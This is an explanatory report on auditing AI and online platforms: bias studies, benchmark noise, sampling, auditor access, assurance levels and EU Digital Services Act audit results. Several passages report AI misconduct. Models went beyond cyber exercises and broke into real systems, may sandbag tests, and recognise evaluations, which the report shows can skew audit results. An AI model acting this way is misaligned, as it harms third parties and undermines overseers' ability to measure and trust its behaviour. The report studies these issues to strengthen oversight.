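*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes conflicting results in published studies of hiring bias in language models. It cites Karvonen and Marks, who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic context, and that interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain such disagreements. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about files for job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. The models rated files one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates.

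None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference after correction for multiple testing. To check that they could have found one, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the rankings. They recovered the larger ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. New wording seemed to reverse the results for Black applicants until the researchers noticed that the groups they were comparing had seen different applications. When they corrected this, the effect of the wording almost disappeared.

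An agent's results also depend on the surrounding software (a scaffold or harness) that the model needs to use tools and retry failed steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another on the same benchmark of software tasks. The effect isn't always this large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that changing the scaffold hardly affected two of three models but changed the third's score by up to 7.5 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models performed best under different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would be perfect.

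Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by up to 27 percentage points, but each test had only 15 tasks. When one test was rerun unchanged, the success rate rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

The memory available to an agent can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources. On another benchmark, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the configurations are documented and match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to reset its limits on time, processors and memory.

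Defects in a test matter more to an auditor than to a customer choosing between products. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. A customer would probably still have chosen the right agent, but an auditor applying a fixed pass mark might have failed one that deserved to pass.

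When a model produces more text than people can read, auditors often use another language model to grade it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a grader that decides which of two models gave the better answer. When only the grader's instructions changed, 162 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome under all seven alternative versions. Most changes were to or from a tie, and total scores could stay close even when many individual outcomes changed. Rerunning the grader with the same instructions reversed the winner for 2% of prompts. An auditor who uses such a grader should have people grade a random sample of the same answers and report how often the two agree.

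The vendor or its supplier may replace the model without telling anyone, so an accurate audit of one version could mislead readers about the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of bias had reversed across model generations. One model favoured applicants with white-sounding names, while others favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

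### Sampling on large platforms

An auditor can use a computer to analyse every score from the hiring tool, but a social network has too many posts for an auditor to read them all. Rules for platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act require auditors to justify the size of their samples and how they chose them. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to choose a sample.

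| Method | How the auditor chooses posts | What the sample can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every post has an equal chance | How common a violation is across the platform | It contains few examples of anything rare |
| Convenience | The auditor takes whatever is easiest to obtain, such as posts with a certain hashtag | That a problem exists | It cannot show how common the problem is |
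| Probability proportional to size | Larger units, such as countries with more orders to remove illegal content, have a greater chance | Overall rates, with more effort where the problem seems largest | It needs figures that even the platform may lack |
| Stratified | The auditor divides posts by language, country or type and samples each part | A separate result for each part | Too many divisions leave too few posts in each |

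The conclusions an auditor can draw also depend on whether the sample is taken before or after moderation. A sample from before moderation shows what people upload and which risks are emerging. One from after moderation shows what users see and what the moderators missed, but it omits posts the platform removed, including any it removed wrongly. Outsiders can usually obtain only the second kind, which deteriorates as posts become unavailable. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts were lost this way each month over the first year and a half. A sample from a quiet month is also weak evidence about disinformation before an election.

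A good sample can still produce unreliable results if reviewers judge the same post differently. For example, a post saying "Yes, let's do that" is harmless unless it answers a call for violence. Sekwenz and colleagues propose writing a codebook for each risk, having two or more people classify every post independently, publishing a measure of how often they agree, and having a team of experts settle disputes. Measuring agreement directly tests reproducibility, at least within one audit firm.

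The researchers examined 19 of the first reports under the Act and found that many gave too little detail about sampling for anyone to repeat the work. EY was clearer than most. It typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found an exception.

If 5% of items are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no errors. Finding none in 25 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate of up to 11%. A sample of this size may be adequate for checking whether staff follow a routine procedure, but it would be nearly useless for finding illegal posts that make up one in every thousand, because about 97% of such samples would contain none.

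Auditors of chatbots disagree about whether to sample ordinary use. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must sample models when the models do not detect that they are being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, replies that a random sample of conversations cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can use random samples to estimate how often known problems occur, and deliberately difficult tests to uncover problems that ordinary users have not yet met.

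### What to settle before testing

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down all these choices, including the threshold, in a plan with a date that others can check. For the hiring tool, the plan would need at least the following.

- **Population:** which applicants, vacancies and months the conclusion covers, and whether people who abandon the questionnaire count.
- **Sampling plan:** whether the auditor uses every record or a sample, how large each group must be, and what happens to groups that are too small.
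- **Version tested:** the model, prompt, temperature, tools, cut-off score and computing set-up.
- **Error tolerance:** the largest acceptable gap, the confidence level and power, and the verdict when the interval contains the limit.
- **Analysis plan:** the groups to compare, the correction for multiple comparisons, the treatment of missing data, the number of repeated runs and the method of grading.
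- **Expiry:** the date or change to the tool after which the result no longer applies.

Much of this takes little extra work. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures, including the rule for dropping small groups and how much results vary between random runs. None of them requires demographic data that an institution does not already hold. Zhang and Chu also propose that auditors declare which computing configurations are acceptable and report how the verdict varies across them, separately from sampling uncertainty.

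An auditor with a fixed plan can still follow up a surprising result. Vohra and Ravikiran added five tests after their main analysis, labelled them as later additions and kept them out of the original 36 comparisons. An audit firm could do the same, so that readers know which results it might have gone looking for after its main analysis.

New York's law handles expiry most crudely. An audit lasts for a year however often the vendor updates the tool, and the law sets no limit on the age of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports that appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York City, but the audit could still cover a version that the vendor has since replaced. An audit should therefore also expire when the vendor changes the model, the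 prompt or the cut-off, unless the auditor repeats an agreed set of tests and the results stay within the error tolerance.

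## Access: what an auditor must be able to see

If an audit result is to expire when the vendor changes its tool, someone outside the company has to find out about the change. The vendor might replace the model or rewrite the prompt while the page where recruiters read the scores looks the same. The auditor therefore needs the vendor's release records as well as the scores to detect such changes, and needs other evidence to support other conclusions.

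### Five levels of access

Suppose the hiring tool now runs on a general-purpose language model that the vendor rents from a frontier developer. The table lists five levels of access an auditor might have to the tool, the model and the two companies. The claims are invented.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as any customer would | In March, the tool gave similar scores to 500 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex | The model would be harmless without its filters |
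| Privileged interface | Query unreleased versions, switch off filters, read the model's written reasoning | Without filters, the model helped with 3 of 100 dangerous requests | No wording exists that would make it help with the other 97 |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's weights and activations, and train it further | The model's calculations distinguish men from women even when a CV omits the applicant's sex | The developer obtained its training data lawfully |
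| Training data and documentation | Search the data, read test reports and design records | The auditor's test questions do not appear in the training data | Staff follow the written procedure for updates |
| Staff and internal decisions | Interview employees, read minutes and approvals | A manager saw the bias test before approving the release | The released tool treats men and women alike |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and activations are the values it calculates while processing a particular input.

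These levels cover different subjects, so more of one can't always make up for a lack of another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who has all of the model's weights would still need this material to judge how the developer built it. Conversely, staff could honestly describe a careful release procedure even if the tool passes 30% of men and 19% of women.

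Deeper access isn't always worth the effort. To estimate a gap in interview rates, an auditor mainly needs many queries, as Goyal and colleagues found in simulated audits. Claims about a whole company require the most access, which Brundage and colleagues say should be proportionate to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give. They list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

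### The argument against black-box audits

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. As of early 2024, every publicly known voluntary outside audit of a leading model had relied on black-box access with limited documentation. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit.

A model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so queries can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 random requests and sees no failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a model that handles a million requests a day. Some failures occur only when the input contains a particular trigger, which random requests would almost never include.

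The auditor's choice of queries also affects the result, especially if the developer knows the test in advance. A model might pass a simple test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that the developer could later remove. The auditor can't reliably determine which by asking the model why it refused, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made them.

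Casper and colleagues then argue that deeper access would fill these gaps. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but with access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Training data and design records help the auditor trace a fault to its source.

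They argue that a weak audit can do harm because it may lead the public or a regulator to trust a system on false grounds and examine it less closely.

The argument is strongest when an auditor must conclude that something is absent, such as a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger. It is weaker for claims about rates, which an auditor can estimate from a sound sample of outputs. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the tools for studying internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models, so even full access would not let an auditor guarantee that a failure is absent.

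*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. Its practical case for starting there is that queries produce concrete evidence about the specific system, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor investigate cases that have not yet arisen. The paper also maintains that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee no longer holds for models that can recognise a test.

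### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have objected to deeper access for years. In its 2021 comments on the EU's draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but it does not extend to weights or training data.

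The trade-secret objection is partly valid. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees the probability a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to infer details of its design. Details of the training data could help a competitor copy the developer's methods. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors.

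Security became a more pressing concern in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months after reporting the incident.

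This is good evidence that outside evaluators need strict security, but it doesn't favour black-box access. The harm came from running a capable model with an internet connection, which an evaluator can do without seeing the model's internals.

Deeper access also takes more money and time. The developer must assign staff to supervise the auditor, who may ask for weeks that the release schedule does not allow. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the work and following common standards, which would shorten negotiations. They also infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the expense and delay, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. The inference is weak because companies currently help choose the terms of those assessments.

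### Arrangements that keep secrets secure

An auditor can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The developer can also supply a mock model and mock data so that the auditor can develop tests before submitting them to run on the real ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. Withholding the weights does not by itself keep them secret, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of other information.

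The auditor can examine the most sensitive material at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer show some records to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly.

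Other industries use more ordinary precautions that would suit the hiring vendor. The vendor could give the auditor a temporary account that shows only the records the work requires, and log every file the auditor opens. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where the parties can analyse data without revealing it to one another. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models.

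People are still working out which access arrangements should become standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with experts, which involved 39 people in all. Google supported the project.

These arrangements all address leaks, but none of them helps a company that fears what the auditor will find. Casper and colleagues think this fear may also explain developers' reluctance, because an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

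### What developers grant and what evaluators receive

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' account of practices that member companies use or have considered, so it doesn't show what access any one company has granted. It says access should be "appropriate", and the developer should provide "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and model weights. It also says assessors must first show that they can handle sensitive material.

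How much an assessor needs to see depends on the task. To check a developer's results, an assessor may need the model, the test methods and the original findings. The Forum says exact replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which are often difficult to obtain. Assessors who design their own tests typically need more hands-on use of the model, although a representative version and existing documents may be enough. The Forum says a version with limited safety training might help, and it calls for "sufficient time" to review a developer's safety reasoning.

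Outside evaluators have often reported having less access than they needed to support their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that it had "limited access to information about the model" that mattered for interpreting the results (Future of Life Institute, 2026). METR added that its tests were not robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Charnock and colleagues describe another case, in which OpenAI assured METR that OpenAI's own results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is useful, but an evaluator cannot check it without seeing the results.

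Evaluators have also had little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Too little time can lead evaluators to raise false alarms as well as miss dangers.

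Access has improved in some cases. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluators could read the model's written reasoning and had more time. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But the terms vary between engagements. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

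The two accounts are compatible, since a developer can provide what it considers the minimum while the evaluator finds it inadequate. The disagreement is over who defines "necessary" and "appropriate". The EU code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the requirement is as vague as the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy". Charnock and colleagues propose three specific levels: black-box access with minimal information for a minor update; limited access to internals with substantial information for a large gain in ability; and full access to internals with comprehensive information for a step change in ability, or for a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

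Greater access to records can expose problems that neither party was looking for. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff noticed the missing set only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

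### Auditors without permission

Journalists and academics often study systems whose owners have not agreed to an audit. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and the *Gender Shades* tests of facial analysis both began without such agreement. Outsiders can examine more when data are public. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers examined widely used public training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. They could not have done this with a private dataset.

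These investigators can lose their access or face a lawsuit. Testing a job site with invented applicants usually breaks its terms of service, and many platforms also prohibit automated data collection. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were gathering data on political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. US researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles would not break that law merely by violating the sites' terms. The sites could still ban the researchers or sue them for violating the terms.

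Participants in a workshop described by Stanford HAI called for legal and technical "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed certain rules, and a technical one would stop a company from closing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to people who act in good faith and follow established best practices, so that careless testers remain liable for harm. NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, a US government report, cites public comments that go further, including calls to give qualified researchers access to models and to let third parties audit the sources of training data.

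A safe harbour protects researchers but gives them no new evidence. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides some protection and some new evidence for research on very large platforms and search engines. Researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain non-public data to study certain risks to society. A company concerned about its security or trade secrets has 15 days to request a change and must propose another way to provide the evidence. The regulator then decides. The rule does not cover hiring tools unless they belong to such a platform.

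### Whether the tested system is the real one

Even an auditor with excellent access may test a different version of a model from the one people use. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic places on its general-release models. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model can do, but it does not show what a customer could get it to do. A test with the safeguards on would not show the model's full capabilities. The developer may also change the model between the test and its release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a longer evaluation period makes this more likely. The auditor can detect such changes by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested files and comparing it with that of the released version.

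A fingerprint can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the model is the same in both cases. Recruiters who read CVs carefully only while someone is watching would pose a similar problem for an examiner.

Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December 2026, draws on the institute's tests of models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one such test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

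The 96% figure comes from one test of one model. It counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it was unsure or behaved no differently. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an AI judge scores evidence from the model's internals that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

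To interpret a result, an auditor needs to know how often the model identifies requests as tests and whether it responds to those requests differently. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests that it identifies as tests and 90% of those that it does not. If it identifies 96% of the auditor's requests as tests, the auditor measures a refusal rate of 98.6%. Users whose requests it does not identify as tests would get help with 10% of dangerous requests, about seven times the 1.4% measured in the audit. If the model refused equally often in both situations, its ability to identify tests would not affect the result.

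Models from more than one company can recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

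If a model can recognise tests, the case for giving auditors access beyond the public interface is stronger. An auditor who can study the model's internals may be able to tell when it is treating a situation as a test, even if its output doesn't mention one. Records of ordinary use, with personal details removed, would let the auditor compare the model's behaviour during tests with its behaviour outside them. An auditor with neither kind of access should at least report how often the model's output mentioned a possible test.

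### What a binding rule must settle

The law should name the evidence an auditor has a right to see, because a duty to provide "appropriate access" would leave disputes over access to the parties' bargaining power. For a hiring tool, this evidence would include applicants' scores and outcomes, the history of updates, every bias test and the approvals for each release. For a frontier model with potentially dangerous abilities, it would also include versions of the model without safeguards, its written reasoning, the developer's full test results and secure access to the model's internals.

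An auditor's right of access has to bind whoever holds the evidence. For hiring tools, that is mostly the vendor, which has no contract with the auditor and may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A legislature could address this by barring employers from using a tool unless its vendor has agreed to provide the evidence.

The EU code's 20 business days would be a reasonable minimum for a new frontier model, though a small update may need less. The period should begin when the auditor has working access to the version intended for release. Otherwise the developer could use up most of it on paperwork, or supply an early version and replace it in the final week. If the developer makes a material change, the auditor should get time to repeat the affected tests.

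Some requests will be excessive, and a developer needs a way to challenge them. Casper and colleagues propose that someone adjudicate these disputes but don't say who. Article 40 offers a workable model. A regulator decides by a fixed deadline, and the company must suggest an alternative. The auditor's time should stop running while the regulator decides, or a company could use it up simply by objecting.

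The auditor should have to report every refusal, including what it requested, the reason the vendor gave and which conclusions the missing evidence affects. If the vendor made nine updates and handed over bias tests for only seven, the auditor should report that it asked for the other two and whether the vendor withheld them or never ran them.

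## Levels of assurance and what an audit opinion claims: the EU platform audits

If a hiring tool's vendor hands over bias tests for only seven of the tool's nine updates, the auditor may still reach a conclusion about the tool, but readers should have less confidence in that conclusion. Accountants tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves by stating a level of assurance, either limited or reasonable. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, and EU law requires it for audits of the largest online platforms.

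### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, for example that the gap in interview rates stayed within five percentage points. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention that suggested a larger gap. That statement could be true even if the auditor barely looked, so its value depends on how much work the auditor did. An applicant would probably read either conclusion as a pass.

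The level of assurance describes the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not the quality of the tool, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance that a tool fails. The level also does not show how much the auditor covered. For example, reasonable assurance that the employer published a notice on time is not evidence about the tool's scores.

Auditors also have to decide which errors matter. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for platform audits, defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which errors or deviations, alone or together, would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions.

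Suppose the employer reports a gap of 4.0 points, and the auditor finds three mistakes in its records, each of which made the gap look 0.4 points smaller. None would matter alone, but correcting all three raises the gap to 5.2 points, and the tool fails. A problem can also be material because of how serious it is, regardless of its size. A forged bias test would be material even if the true result was just as good, because the auditor could no longer trust the employer's other records.

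The regulation allows auditors to express the threshold in words or numbers but doesn't specify its level. Errors in company accounts are measured in money, so an accountant can compare them with the year's profit. An auditor of a social network has no common unit for comparing wrongly removed posts with advertisements shown to children.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. Accountants commonly divide it into three factors:

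**Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a material problem arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool will accept an audit risk of 5%. The vendor updates the tool often, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. The vendor tests most updates for bias, so the auditor puts control risk at 0.5. The largest acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%. The auditor needs tests with at least an 87.5% chance of finding a material problem.

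This figure determines how much testing to do. Suppose a problem is material if it affects 5% of applicants' records, and the auditor reports it after finding one affected record. A random sample of *n* records misses the problem with probability 0.95ⁿ, which gives the following sample sizes.

| Control risk | Largest acceptable detection risk | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strong checks) | 62.5% | 10 |
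| 0.5 | 12.5% | 41 |
| 1.0 (no useful checks) | 6.25% | 55 |

EY's usual sample of 25 has a 28% chance of missing the problem, so the audit risk would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.28, or 11%.

With a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of passes can be wrong. In 1,000 audits like this one, 400 tools would have a material problem that the vendor's checks had missed. The auditors would find 350 of these problems and miss 50, which is 5% of the 1,000 audits. If they never raised a false alarm, they would also pass the 600 sound tools, so 50 of the 650 passes, or 7.7%, would be wrong.

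For AI systems, auditors can rarely support such figures with data. The share of New York's published hiring audits with a ratio below 0.8 might serve as a rough estimate of inherent and control risk combined, but employers with poor ratios had good reason not to publish. Control risk is easier to measure, because the auditor can count skipped bias tests or submit deliberately biased versions of the tool and see how often the vendor's test catches them.

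Auditors can easily calculate detection risk for a random sample of records, but doing so is nearly impossible when they search for dangerous abilities in a model that may recognise the test, because nobody knows what share of the ways to bring out an ability they have tried.

The vendor's checks and the auditor's checks can also fail together. If the vendor tested an update on applicants for the wrong kind of job and the auditor reuses that data, the auditor will almost certainly miss the problem the vendor missed. Detection risk is then close to 100%, and audit risk is about 40%. The audit risk model is useful for deciding where to test, but an auditor of an AI system should not publish the model's result as an error rate.

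### What EU law requires

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must give reasonable assurance on the platform's compliance with each of its duties under the relevant chapter of the Act and with any voluntary codes it has signed.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a law review article on the first 19 reports, calls this standard effectively impossible to apply without shared benchmarks. There are few precedents for it even in audits of companies' environmental and social reporting. The criticism is too sweeping, since an auditor can be reasonably sure whether a platform published a report on time and whether the figures match its records. The criticism is much stronger for the duty to reduce risks to society, such as threats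 to public health or civic debate, because nobody has agreed what is enough.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the other 70 are positive. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

Under the European Commission's rules, an audit conclusion of "positive with comments" means that the platform complied. The wording can mislead readers because it sounds like a partial pass. The comments may recommend improvements or criticise the benchmark the platform used to judge its own compliance. A platform can therefore receive this conclusion for meeting a benchmark that its auditor considers poor.

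Before testing, the auditor must analyse the inherent, control and detection risks for each duty, considering factors such as how many users are children. The regulation does not multiply the three risks, and its definitions would not suit the formula that does. It defines inherent risk as the risk of breaking the rules, but control and detection risks concern whether information given to the auditor is false or incomplete, and a platform can break the rules and still report the breach openly.

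The risk analysis must also draw on any reports by the EU's board of national regulators. The Polish communications regulator, UKE (2025), announced the first of these in November 2025 in a notice titled *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. The report covers risks such as child sexual abuse material and dangerous or counterfeit products. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, regulators had searched the platforms' first risk assessments and audits for the most prominent and recurrent risks. A risk that the first auditors overlooked may therefore be missing from the guidance for later auditors, unless regulators found it elsewhere.

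The regulation's report template requires the name, role and qualifications of each member of the audit team, along with a declaration of interests. The auditor must describe the criteria, materiality threshold and planned tests, and report any later changes to the methods. The contract, risk analysis and test results go into annexes.

Platforms must publish the report three months after the audit is complete, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They may remove confidential information from the public version but must send regulators the complete report and their reasons for the removals. A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has a month to explain how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it justifies doing so and proposes another way to comply.

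### What the first two rounds reported

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 2024 audit reports with the 23 published in 2025. The share of positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

KPMG calls this steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms, and the second round included four platforms that were not in the first. Its percentages also leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the share of negative conclusions would fall if auditors stopped giving conclusions on the duties platforms were most likely to breach.

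The overall opinions hardly changed. One failure is enough to make an overall opinion negative, and 19 of the 23 were negative in 2025. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. A platform with one late notice can receive the same negative opinion as one with many serious breaches, so the overall opinion does not help readers tell them apart.

Auditors also applied the rule inconsistently. KPMG found that X had no negative conclusions on individual duties but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram, which also faced many investigations, received no overall opinion. The regulation allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative, so the opinion on X does not appear to comply.

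Specialists disagree about what the reports concluded. In KPMG's count of the 2024 round, Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion. Zornetta's table of the same round lists no findings of non-compliance for 11 of the 19 services. Part of the difference probably comes from Zornetta's category "partly compliant", which does not exist in the regulation.

In 2025 Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, although it kept the same auditor. Its compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have become stricter. The counting method also contributed, because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article.

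The audits did find errors where there was something definite to check. Zornetta reports that Deloitte recalculated figures in Zalando's transparency report from the company's internal data and got different numbers. It also found mistakes in the number of government orders that Booking.com had reported. In 2025, 43% of the audit reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it.

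### What the auditors left to the platforms

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, published by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, is the most detailed criticism of the first round. It identifies five shortcomings: auditors skipped duties under investigation, failed to set meaningful criteria, did little testing, checked the procedure of risk assessments more than their substance, and avoided judging algorithms.

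The weak criteria contributed to several other problems. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the wording of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta barred it from giving opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient but found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

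The regulation encourages this approach because auditors must base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Deloitte's summary of the final rules notes that many audit firms and platforms had asked for this, and that the Commission removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. The firms were reasonably concerned, according to Zornetta, that platforms would be hard to compare if each auditor wrote its own criteria. But letting each platform write them does not solve that problem.

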